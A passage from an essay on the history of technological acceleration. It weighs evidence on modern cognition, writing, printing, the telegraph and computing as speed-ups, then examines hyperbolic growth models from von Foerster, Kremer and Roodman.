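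Taken at face value, the group averages show that edge per gram improved by about 50% over more than two million years. That is extremely slow, but the measure leaves out glue, string, fitted clothing and boats, which probably mattered more to the people who had them.

### What the starting date does to the sequence

The uncertainty about dates greatly affects how regular the sequence looks. If writing began around 3300 BC, European printing around 1450 and electronic computing around 1945, the gap from writing to printing is about 4,750 years and the gap from printing to computing is about 495, roughly a tenth as long.

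| Possible start of the sequence | Reason for choosing it | Gap to writing | Compared with the gap from writing to printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years ago | Klein's mutation | 44,700 years | 9 times as long |
| 100,000 years ago | Faster innovation in Africa | 94,700 years | 20 times as long |
| 300,000 years ago | Start of the Middle Stone Age | 294,700 years | 62 times as long |
| 600,000 years ago | Tools more complex than the baseline | 594,700 years | 125 times as long |

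The gaps shrink whichever starting date we choose. With a start 50,000 years ago, each gap is about a tenth of the one before. Moving the start back to 300,000 years ago makes the first gap 62 times the second, while the second is still only ten times the third. The nearly constant ratio therefore depends on the 50,000-year date, which most specialists no longer accept.

The choice of start date also changes the forecast. Extending the series by its average ratio puts the next speed-up after computing in about 1997 with the latest start date and in about 1959 with the earliest. If modern behaviour developed intermittently over 200,000 years, it has no single date, so the first gap has no definite length.

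### Population as the rival cause

If innovation did speed up about 100,000 years ago, the cause may have been a change in the number of people and how much contact they had, rather than a change in their brains. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) proposed this in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*. They built on a mathematical model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed to explain why the people of Tasmania lost complex tools.

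In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, with the commonest result falling short by an amount $\alpha$. Results also vary, to a degree set by $\beta$, so an occasional learner does better than the teacher and becomes the model for the next generation. A larger group has more chances of such a success. Skill therefore changes in each generation by, on average,

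$$\Delta z = \beta(\ln N + 0.577) - \alpha.$$

If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, skill declines in any group of fewer than about 83 learners and improves in larger ones. A group of 830 gains about $2.3\beta$ per generation, and a group of 8,300 gains about $4.6\beta$. A single rise in population can therefore produce a lasting speed-up with no change in human ability. But each tenfold rise adds the same $2.3\beta$ or so to the pace, so progress keeps accelerating only if the population keeps multiplying.

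Powell and colleagues simulated this on a computer, with many groups and movement between them. A summary on the anthropology blog Dienekes (2009) reports that groups with high and low skill could coexist for long periods, and that a group's skill depended on local population density or on migration. Using genetic data, Powell and colleagues then estimated that Europe, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa each had about the same population density when signs of modern behaviour appeared there. They also cited evidence that a harsher climate would have reduced density in sub-Saharan Africa when modern behaviour temporarily disappeared there. The result is attractive because one cause would explain both the different dates and the losses.

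However, the model relies on some strong assumptions. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports that Bentley and O'Brien, who themselves favour the population explanation, suggest the simulation's result may be an artefact. Henrich's and Powell's models use a distribution of skill in which exceptional performers are fairly common. If skill followed the ordinary bell curve, the best person in a large group would not be as far ahead of the rest, and group size would matter less. Both models also assume that learners strongly prefer the most skilled teachers. People who copy at random or follow social cues would spread exceptional skill less reliably.

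The archaeological evidence is also disputed. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues reviewed it and found no data showing that modern behaviour arose while populations were growing, or that population size directly affects how fast a society innovates. They added that the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with the predictions, according to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016). *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, which compares rock art sites around the world with climate-based population estimates, supports the population explanation.

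Sterelny and Hiscock think contact between groups matters more than population density. If neighbouring groups are hostile, as they are among great apes, crowding them together mostly produces more conflict. Human groups stay open to each other through kinship systems, exchange and shared ritual, which people also had to develop over generations. So contact helped culture accumulate, which in turn made more contact possible. They describe a similar feedback within technology. Glue invented for one tool works on others, and a community that can make string is much closer to having nets, snares, bows and boats.

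This feedback seems to me more believable than either a mutation or population growth alone, and it is close to Crawford's account of progress improving the means of making further progress. It also makes modern cognition a poor candidate for a single, datable speed-up.

Even if there was a speed-up, the pace would still have been very slow afterwards. Bentley and O'Brien put the world's population just before farming at about six million. If only 10,000 people had been alive 100,000 years ago, the population would have doubled about nine times over the next 87,000 years, growing at roughly 0.007% a year. That starting figure is deliberately low, and a larger one would mean even slower growth. I therefore think modern cognition was probably a speed-up, though its date is uncertain and it was small in absolute terms. I see language as an enormous new capacity, but nobody has managed to test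 its effect on the pace.

### Writing

Writing is much easier to date because it leaves traces. Scribes in southern Mesopotamia were using it by the late fourth millennium BC. Most scholars accept two other independent inventions, in China by about 1200 BC and in Mesoamerica during the first millennium BC. Egyptian writing is nearly as old as Mesopotamian, and scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians got the idea from their neighbours. Nearly every other society with writing borrowed a script or at least the idea of one. We therefore have very few independent cases for studying the effects of writing.

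A written record outlasts the person who made it, and other people can check it. They can compare two copies of a text to find the differences, but they can't compare a storyteller's version with the earlier one it replaced. When Ptolemy worked out the moon's motion in Alexandria around AD 150, for example, he used Babylonian eclipse records from as early as 721 BC. No observer lives long enough to collect such data, and small errors in remembered dates would have ruined the calculation.

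Sterelny and Hiscock point out, though, that non-literate societies have many techniques for storing knowledge, including stories, names, places and ritual. The gain from writing was therefore smaller than the difference between perfect records and none, at least for knowledge that those techniques preserved well.

The first scribes didn't use writing for science. Most of the earliest Mesopotamian tablets are accounts of things like grain, animals and labour, and several centuries passed before anyone wrote down literature. Writing was almost certainly necessary for modern science, but it is a weak explanation of the timing, because modern science came almost 5,000 years after the first tablets and needed many other inventions. People could also lose writing. The Greeks stopped using their first script around 1200 BC and didn't write again for roughly four centuries.

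Population was clearly growing faster by the time people had writing. DeLong's figures imply that world population doubled about every 1,000 years between 5000 BC and AD 1500, compared with every 9,000 years or more in the calculation for foragers. (The figures are rough. Bentley and O'Brien give six million people before farming, but DeLong gives only five million in 5000 BC, thousands of years after farming began.) But farming is a more obvious cause of the faster growth than writing, and it spread to many places that had no script.

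### Did states need writing to grow?

The best quantitative evidence about early record-keeping concerns states rather than knowledge. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) uses Seshat, a database in which researchers code what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. The data cover 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions, usually at intervals of a century. Each region's series starts as early in the Neolithic as the evidence allows and stops before the region's industrial revolution.

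An earlier team had combined 51 variables into nine characteristics. Four of these measure scale: population, territory, size of the capital and number of levels in the hierarchy. The others are writing, texts, money, government and infrastructure. Shin and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of variables along which cases differ most. The main combination accounts for 77% of the variation and is roughly overall complexity, since all nine characteristics rise with it. The next accounts for only 6%, and is higher for polities with more writing, texts and money than their size would suggest.

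As overall complexity rises, this second score first falls, then rises, then falls again. Shin and colleagues infer that societies mostly grow in size at first, up to a point the researchers call the Scale Threshold. After that, writing, money and texts improve faster than size does. Beyond an Information Threshold, societies again mostly grow in size. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BC, before its first writing, and Iceland was near it around AD 1000. Japan's Kansai region was just short of the Information Threshold in AD 400 and had crossed it by 500. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury and a script modelled on Chinese.

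On this account, writing removes a bottleneck in the growth of states. A ruler can't tax and govern a million people from memory, so a state without good records stops growing or becomes unstable. The order of events also suggests that size created the need for writing. Shin and colleagues suggest that most American societies had no script because, without animals that could carry people or heavy loads, few grew large enough to need one.

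There are good reasons for caution, some of which Shin and colleagues give themselves. They identified the thresholds mainly by looking at the plotted data, consider the database still quite small, and call the thresholds "elastic and porous frontiers". The American sample leaves out the Maya, who had a full writing system, as well as the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. Independent checks are also scarce. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity in the 2026 review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* draw on Seshat.

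The Inca state is the most interesting test of whether large states need writing. It governed millions of people along the Andes without a script, keeping its records on quipus, knotted cords that stored numbers by the type and position of the knots. It is the only American society in this sample to cross the Information Threshold, which it did in the 1400s, yet its score for information relative to size in 1500 was very low. The Inca are a plain counterexample to the claim that large states need writing, but they fit the theory well if such states need only reliable records. In that case, the low score may partly reflect a database that is built around writing and money and gives too little weight to quipus.

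I find the second reading more convincing, because quipus served much the same purpose as the earliest Mesopotamian tablets. But on that reading the credit goes to record-keeping in general rather than to writing, and record-keeping doesn't obviously speed up the growth of knowledge. We can't tell from the Inca case whether cords would eventually have supported anything like Babylonian astronomy, because the Spanish conquest began in the 1530s, only about a century after the empire's main expansion.

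Even if the thresholds are real, they concern how large a state could become, and a larger state doesn't by itself mean faster intellectual progress. Writing could still have sped up progress indirectly by connecting more people and supporting specialists, but the Seshat study doesn't measure inventions or discoveries. There is good evidence that writing gave people a new capacity and made bigger states easier to run. But there is only weak evidence of a lasting rise in the pace of intellectual progress in the centuries after its invention, except in a few fields such as astronomy.

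## Checking the later speed-ups: printing, telegraphy and computing

From about 1450, historians have book prices, city populations and machines with known dates, so they can test for a lasting speed-up more strictly than they can with stone tools or clay tablets.

### Cheaper books

Before 1450 a copyist needed about a year to write out one Bible, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of Boston University lecture slides. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, with reusable metal letters. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that the real price of books had fallen by two-thirds by 1500. Our World in Data quotes an estimate that western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century.

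Book production was growing long before the printing press. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated that it grew by about 1% a year on average from the sixth century through the eighteenth, doubling roughly every 70 years. They think the rise after 1450 probably came from lower prices and higher literacy, so the press may not explain all of it. Joining the records from before and after printing also takes some guesswork, because the series counts individual manuscripts before printing but titles or editions afterwards (Our World in Data, *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*).

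The price record looks more like one large drop than a lasting increase in the rate of decline. A fall of two-thirds in 50 years is about 2% a year. Dutch book prices then took another three centuries to halve, which is about 0.2% a year, and English prices stayed at around a third of their old level until the late 1700s. Printing technology hardly changed in that time. However, a one-off fall in book prices could have permanently sped up learning, so prices alone can't show whether printing caused a lasting speed-up.

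### Did presses make cities grow?

Economists have found no effect of printing on the productivity or income of whole countries. The economic historian Gregory Clark says this is because the book trade was so small that even a huge fall in prices saved the economy very little. Dittmar replied that the main benefits would have been side effects, such as better-educated merchants, and that these would have been local. Books were expensive to transport because they were heavy and could be ruined by damp. Carrying them the roughly 360 km between Lyon and Poitiers added 20% to their price.

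He therefore compared cities. By 1500, 205 European cities had a press. City income data from the period don't exist, so he used population, reasoning that prosperous cities attract people. After allowing for differences in size, location, universities, political status and institutions, he found that cities with early presses grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than cities without them. They had not grown significantly faster in the century before 1500.

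But printers chose where to settle, and they may have picked cities that were about to prosper anyway. Dittmar needed something that made an early press more likely but had no other connection with growth, and he chose distance from Mainz. The precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony needed for good type was a trade secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. Most of the men who founded presses elsewhere had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. So the technique spread outwards from Mainz, and a city's distance from Mainz was partly luck.

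Among 410 cities, doubling the distance from Mainz lowered the chance of an early press by about 4 percentage points and growth over the following century by about 2%. If distance affected growth only through presses, then having a press raised growth by 25 times that 2%, or about 50%. Compounding and using unrounded figures bring the estimate to 78%.

The design is clever, but the headline figure is very uncertain, with a statistical margin that runs from about 1% to more than 200%. The test on the period before printing is also weak. Between 1400 and 1500, cities farther from Mainz already grew more slowly, and the estimated effect of distance was larger than in the following century. That estimate is not statistically significant only because it is so imprecise. (An earlier version of the analysis, which compared cities within countries, found an effect of the opposite sign, also not significant.)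 The data therefore don't rule out that cities near Mainz were already on a faster growth path.

Dittmar also repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. This is only weakly reassuring, because some of the estimates are implausibly large. That usually happens when distance from a city barely predicts which places got a press, and a null result is then almost guaranteed.

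Even if presses made cities grow, city growth is a poor measure of ideas. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. Some of printing cities' extra growth could have come from people who would otherwise have moved elsewhere, with no gain for Europe as a whole. Dittmar's estimate that printing accounted for 18% to 68% of European city growth assumes this didn't happen.

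The location of the growth suggests that commerce benefited most. Ports with presses grew far more than other ports, although the comparison includes only 16 ports with presses. Inland cities with presses grew slightly more than those without, but that difference could easily be chance. Dittmar connects this pattern with printed handbooks that taught merchants currency conversion, interest and bookkeeping. The first known printed mathematics book, from Treviso in 1478, was written for young people going into trade. Dittmar and Seabold later found that the printing of works on business education was associated with individual achievement and city growth. Dittmar thinks print probably mattered less for industrial techniques, because they spread mostly when skilled workers moved.

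The timing is also ambiguous. Cities with early presses were about 21% ahead of similar cities by 1600, 30% by 1700 and 35% by 1800, so they gained most of their lead in the first century. This pattern fits a one-off gain, but it also fits a lasting speed-up that spread to other cities, since anyone could learn to cast type once the technique was no longer secret.

### Print and modern science

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein makes the best-known case that printing had a lasting effect on ideas. A scribe who copies an astronomical table makes mistakes, and the next scribe adds more. A printer makes hundreds of near-identical copies, so astronomers in different countries can discuss the same page, report errors and see them corrected in the next edition. Cheap books also let one scholar compare rival authorities. The Danish astronomer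 Tycho Brahe could study both Ptolemy and Copernicus in print and notice where they disagreed with each other and with his observations. On this account, knowledge stopped decaying and began to accumulate, which would be a true speed-up.

Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), replied that early print was not reliable in this way. Printers pirated each other's books, altered texts and corrected sheets during a print run, so copies of a single edition could differ. When Galileo published his telescope observations in 1610, an unauthorised edition with cruder pictures of the moon came out in Frankfurt within the year. A reader far from Venice could not easily tell which version to trust. Johns argues that print became trustworthy only because printers, booksellers, authors and learned societies worked to make it so.

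Johns's objection is strong against the claim that the press itself made texts stable. It does less to weaken the rest of Eisenstein's case, because a scholar with 50 unreliable books can still catch errors that one with a single unreliable manuscript would miss. Pirated editions also spread ideas. The objection matters more for the date and cause of the speed-up. If print needed trusted institutions before it could support science, the speed-up happened largely in the seventeenth century. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, more than 200 years after Gutenberg.

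The Roots of Progress sides with Eisenstein in crediting the press with powering Europe's new scientific culture. The order of events fits, since Copernicus published in 1543, after the press arrived, and it is hard to imagine the next century's science relying on handwritten copies alone. But this timing is most of the evidence, and Europe was also gaining universities, ocean trade and knowledge of new continents at the same time.

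### China printed first

China had printing centuries before Europe but no scientific or industrial revolution of its own, which suggests that printing alone isn't enough to speed up progress. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century, and the oldest surviving printed book with a date is a Buddhist text from 868. They also had movable characters by around 1000, according to Boston University.

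Chinese printing relied on a different technique, but the difference doesn't look large enough to explain the difference in outcome. The script has thousands of characters, so movable type saved much less work than it did with an alphabet, and most printers kept to woodblocks. But woodblock printing was cheap and flexible, because a printer could store the blocks and print more copies when needed without tying up metal type. Books became common under the Song dynasty (960–1279).

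A better reply is that printing did help China for a while. The Song period was unusually inventive, and in Morris's estimates Song China regained the Roman level of energy use. Then the Mongols conquered the country, so someone who thinks printing speeds up intellectual progress can argue that war cut its effects short.

That is possible, but later dynasties printed on a large scale for centuries without a comparable take-off. Printing alone was probably not enough, and Europe probably had something else as well. Candidates include rival states that couldn't all suppress the same idea, independent universities, and a large market for practical books. We can't tell from two cases which of these mattered. A need for several ingredients fits quite well with Crawford's picture of many reinforcing causes, but much less well with a sequence in which the printing step alone caused the speed-up.

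### Ten days to a few minutes

The electric telegraph is missing from most versions of the sequence, but it is an unusually clean test of faster communication because it sped up messages without changing ships, factories or crops.

Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, studied the telegraph cable that connected Europe and the United States on 28 July 1866. Before the cable, news took ten days on average to cross the Atlantic by steamship (VoxEU, *How information frictions affect trade and price patterns*). Afterwards it crossed almost at once. She collected cotton prices, shipments and news reports from historical newspapers. Because the change was sudden, she could compare the same market shortly before and after it.

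Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, cotton exporters in New York had to guess what British buyers would pay when their shipments arrived, and their latest news from Britain was more than a week old. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes one episode in which demand rose in Britain, but New York prices didn't jump until a steamship brought the news on 9 October. Merchants then shipped an unusually large quantity.

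After the cable, the gap between cotton prices in the two countries became smaller and steadier. Trade grew and became more volatile. The extra volatility was a sign that the market was working better, because merchants could now match their shipments to demand. Steinwender put the benefit at about 8% of the annual value of the trade.

An 8% gain is large for a single invention in one market, but small compared with the speed-up in communication itself. Cotton merchants were better off every year after 1866, but the result doesn't imply that they became better off at a faster rate. The study doesn't measure whether scientists or inventors learned more quickly by telegraph, and few of them could have afforded the first transatlantic messages.

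### The price of a calculation

Computing is the best-documented speed-up in the sequence. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered data on 253 devices and methods of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He assigned a speed of 1 to a person working by hand, who takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and about 80 seconds to multiply them. He then calculated each device's cost per unit of computation.

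For a long time, machines sped up calculation only modestly. Burroughs, a calculator company, claimed in a 1909 advertisement that its machine made a clerk six times as fast. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an expert with an abacus beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five rounds. Before the Second World War, the best devices were between 10 and 100 times as fast as a person.

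The cost of a calculation began to fall much faster in about 1944. Before then, it had fallen by less than 1% a year, after inflation. In the following decade it fell by about 36% a year, and between 1985 and 1995 by about 52% a year. From 1850 to 2006, it fell about seven-trillion-fold. Nordhaus had to chain together several measures of performance, which could have introduced a large error. As a check, a colleague had one computer carry out a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. In that test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times according to the chained index.

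Computing itself undeniably sped up, starting at a clear date, and progress stayed rapid for more than 60 years afterwards. Its record is much better than that of printing, where book prices fell once and then nearly stopped falling. But computing fits the sequence only if cheaper computing also sped up progress in general.

### Scientists on an early network

The most direct evidence on research comes from BITNET, a network that linked universities by email from 1981. It was close to the kind of network Harnad had in mind. Universities joined in different years, so researchers can compare those already connected with those not yet connected.

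*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) tests whether universities were more likely to write papers together once both had joined Bitnet, an early computer network. It compares every pair among 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. Collaboration rose by 40% to 50%. Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working with top-ranked ones. Surprisingly, pairs in the same area benefited more than distant pairs, perhaps because email works best between people who can also meet.

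The seven journals published no more papers over time, so this study measures who worked together, not whether science went faster. Two other studies of BITNET come closer to measuring that. Winkler, Levin and colleagues, in *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,114 life scientists over 25 years and found that those with access to the network were more productive. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that university patents rose by about 0.3 a year for every 100,000 people living nearby, mostly because of inventors who had never worked together before. Corporate inventors, who had no access, showed no change, which makes it less likely that the connected regions were simply booming.

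The average university patent received fewer citations after BITNET arrived, although total citations still rose. This suggests that some of the extra patents were less important. Together, these studies are good evidence that networks helped science, and they fit Bentley and O'Brien's idea that progress depends on how many people are in contact. They don't show how long the effect lasted, because the comparison ends once every university is connected.

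### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By then computing had been getting cheaper very quickly for four decades, but American productivity growth had slowed.

US productivity growth did eventually rise. Official figures show that output per hour grew by roughly 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and then by nearly 3% a year until about 2005. A 2013 literature review by Federico Biagi, quoted in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), concluded that computing played a major role, both through the companies that made computers and through those that bought them.

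After about 2005, productivity growth fell back to around 1.5% and stayed near that rate until the end of the 2010s. Ten years of growth at twice the usual pace left American workers producing about 16% more per hour than they otherwise would have. This valuable gain raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, which fits Philippon's finding of no lasting break for computers.

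Growth in the leading economies did not rise permanently after computing, which is a serious difficulty for the sequence. Defenders can point to poor records for language, writing and printing, but computing has excellent records, including prices for individual machines and annual national accounts. They have three main replies.

A technology can improve quickly for decades before it is a large enough part of the economy to affect growth noticeably. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. If capital earns about 30% of national income and all of this equipment improves by 45% a year, it would add about 0.01 percentage points to growth in 1945 and about 0.3 points in 2000. The second figure is probably too high, because software didn't improve at that rate. The 23-fold difference still explains why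 computers didn't show up in the economic statistics of the 1950s.

Companies also need time to learn how to use computers. Coyle and Hampton argue that computing power no longer holds productivity back. Firms also need software, skilled staff and a different way of organising work, and only a minority have combined all three.

Delay is a convincing explanation for the years before 1995 but a poor one for the years after 2005, when computers were a much larger part of the economy and smartphones and cloud computing were spreading fast. A defender can say that these newer technologies have their own delay, but without a limit on its length, this claim is as hard to refute as the one about printing.

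**Mismeasurement.** Perhaps growth did rise and the statistics missed it. Official price indexes do understate how fast computing got cheaper, and if statisticians think that prices fell less than they did, they also think that output rose less than it did. Coyle and Hampton compared the official American index for chips with their own estimates of the cost of computation. Their published rates are logarithmic, and in ordinary percentages they look like this:

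| Period | Yearly fall in cost, ordinary processors | Yearly fall in cost, graphics chips | Yearly fall in the official chip index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no data | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% | 3% |

The official index was badly wrong, most of all during the boom. For ordinary processors, the error was about 30 percentage points a year before 2005, 14 points in the next decade, and almost nothing after that. Correcting it would raise growth more in the good years than in the bad ones, so the slowdown would look worse. This result is weaker if we leave out one of the four processor tests, which shows costs rising after 2015, because the error after 2015 is then around 5 points. Graphics chips, which run most AI, also kept getting cheaper quickly, but even an index that gives them a large weight has a smaller error than in 2000–2005.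 Coyle and Hampton cite a study by David Byrne and colleagues that counted transistors and found both a smaller chip boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown afterwards.

Chips are only a small part of the economy. The official figures also leave out most of the value of free services such as search engines and online maps, but the missing amount would have to be enormous to explain the slowdown. If true growth had stayed at 3% while the statistics recorded 1.5%, after 15 years the official figures would have been missing about a fifth of the country's output. The error would also have to be new, since a constant error doesn't change the growth rate. Mismeasurement can probably account for some of the slowdown, but it would be very surprising if it accounted for most of it.

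**An offsetting slowdown.** Computing may have sped up progress while something else slowed it down. The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues documented is the best of several good candidates. On this view, growth would have dropped well below its actual rate without computers.

This is the most plausible of the three replies. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the economy without computers. British evidence counts against its simplest version, in which computing pushed growth up while the rest of the economy dragged it down. If that were right, the slowdown should have come from outside the digital industries. The information and communication sector remained the fastest-growing part of the British economy, but its own productivity growth more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019. Coyle and Hampton report that it was one of the largest contributors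 to the national slowdown.

If each new technology has to contribute more to offset the fading effect of the last, a series of great inventions can continue for a long time without any acceleration. If this argument keeps computing in the sequence, AI could belong there too and still leave growth at about 2% a year.

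## Fitting the long-run record: steady acceleration or a few jumps

Even if writing, printing and computing each had only a small effect on growth, progress as a whole could still have accelerated over thousands of years. Several researchers have looked for this acceleration by fitting a curve to the entire record of world population or output, without deciding in advance which inventions mattered. Some see smooth acceleration, while others see long periods of roughly constant growth separated by one or more jumps.

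### How a smooth curve reaches infinity

The smooth model has a single equation. If $y$ is the size of the population or the economy, its growth rate is

$$g = s\,y^{B}.$$

Here $s$ sets the overall pace and $B$ sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. If $B$ is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If $B$ is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, which gives the hyperbola with doublings of 1,000, 500 and 250 years. If $B$ is 0.5, an economy has to be four times as large to grow twice as fast.

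Any $B$ above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date. When $y$ grows at rate $g$, $y^B$ grows at rate $Bg$, so the growth rate itself rises according to

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = B g^2.$$

The inverse of the growth rate is easier to follow, because it falls by the same amount every year:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{g}\right) = -B.$$

Growth becomes infinite when $1/g$ reaches zero. Starting from a current growth rate of $g_0$, that takes

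$$T = \frac{1}{B\,g_0} \text{ years.}$$

Starting from 1% annual growth, the model reaches infinity in 100 years if $B$ is 1 and in 200 years if $B$ is 0.5. A smaller $B$ delays the date, but the date stays finite as long as $B$ is positive.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that used this formula to date "doomsday" to Friday 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), they fitted their curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. Their best fit had a $B$ of almost exactly 1. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can also communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster.

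The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen notes in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way, which strictly runs until 2032. But to reach infinity by then with a $B$ of 1, population would already have to be growing by about 18% a year, and it is growing by about 1%.

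World population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk reports that, according to the formula, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Instead, there are about 8.3 billion people, and *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how many countries have shifted from worrying about overpopulation to worrying about falling birth rates.

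The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the forecasts looked remarkably accurate until about 1993. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-ups, including a 1987 note titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The formula's early success, from 1960 to 1990, doesn't favour the hyperbola over plain exponential growth. The formula gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990. Extending the 1950s growth rate of about 1.8% a year from 1960 gives 5.2 billion, and the actual figure was about 5.3 billion.

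The failed date refutes the claim that population would stay on the curve. It also shows that a curve can fit 2,000 years of data and still go badly wrong within a few decades. It doesn't refute the claim that population growth accelerated before 1960. It is also only weak evidence about whether more people produce more ideas, because the forecast failed when people in richer societies chose to have fewer children. Output could in principle have kept accelerating anyway.

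Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the original paper with von Foerster and describes its doomsday date as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks the paper's larger point was that complex systems adapt and regulate themselves, so past data can't reliably predict them. That warning applies just as much to later curves for world output.

### More people, more ideas

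Von Foerster's paper had only a loose account of why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a more precise one. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population:

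$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,p,$$

where $A$ is technology, $p$ is population and $c$ is how inventive the average person is. In the Malthusian trap, population's growth rate is a fixed multiple of technology's, so it is also proportional to population, and $B$ is 1.

One objection is that populous countries such as China and India have not been the most inventive in modern times. Kremer replies that technology crosses borders, even if slowly. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it can use inventions from at least as many people. He also allows that poor people may have less chance to invent, which could hold back a country whose large population keeps it poor. But as long as the Malthusian trap kept average income constant over the centuries, total invention would still have risen with world population.

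The result also holds fairly well if each invention raises technology by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, as in the additive view of productivity. By Kremer's calculation, the population growth rate would then rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth would still be super-exponential.

We can use his population table for a rough check. The last column below shows the growth rate we would expect if growth were exactly proportional to population, with the proportion set from the 1960s figures.

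| Date | Population (millions) | Growth over the next period, per year | Growth if proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 BC | 3.3 | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.005% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139% | 0.033% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.113% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.189% | 0.177% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249% | 0.284% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.332% | 0.407% |
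| 1850 | 1,200 | 0.396% | 0.801% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015% | 2.015% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810% | 2.970% |

In the rows from AD 1 to 1960, the simple rule is never wrong by much more than a factor of two. The table leaves out some bad periods, such as the fourteenth century, when the Black Death made growth negative. The rule does very badly for early farmers, whose numbers in 4000 BC grew about 15 times as fast as it implies. Population then rose 24-fold by AD 1 without any lasting rise in the growth rate. This looks more like a jump when farming arrived, followed by thousands of years of bumpy but roughly constant growth.

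Kremer's simple model also can't explain the recent slowdown. In a more general version, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and population growth eventually falls. This version is consistent with the slowdown, but Kremer published it in 1993, long after growth had peaked.

### Thousands of possible histories

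Roodman switched from population to gross world product, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. He also adapted mathematics from finance in which random shocks feed into later growth. Kremer's statistical method instead fits a smooth equation and treats each departure from it as a separate error. But if growth depends on size, a plague that kills a third of the population has lasting effects, because later growth starts from a smaller base.

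Each run of his model is a different possible history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, shows 20 runs that all start from the estimated output of 10,000 BC. One explodes by 3000 BC, while others haven't exploded by AD 5000. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones.

Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is far above zero and implies that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. When the model starts from 2019 output, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He treats the date as a sign of direction and instability, not as a literal forecast. Output could rise enormously without becoming infinite, or the system could collapse.

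The estimate is fairly robust to the changes he makes to the data. Using other periods and spacings gives a $B$ between 0.43 and 0.63. Cutting the earliest output figures by nearly two-thirds moves the median date to 2050, and nearly tripling them moves it to 2043.

However, how inevitable the explosion looks depends heavily on the starting date. The model makes a take-off from 10,000 BC almost certain when fitted to data starting then, but it gives humanity's ancestors only about a 2% chance of ever taking off when the data start a million years BC. Roodman prefers the 10,000 BC start, partly because the earlier figures are so speculative and partly because he thinks language changed how ideas spread.

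A simple check shows how far recent growth has fallen behind. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year. Putting that into the formula gives

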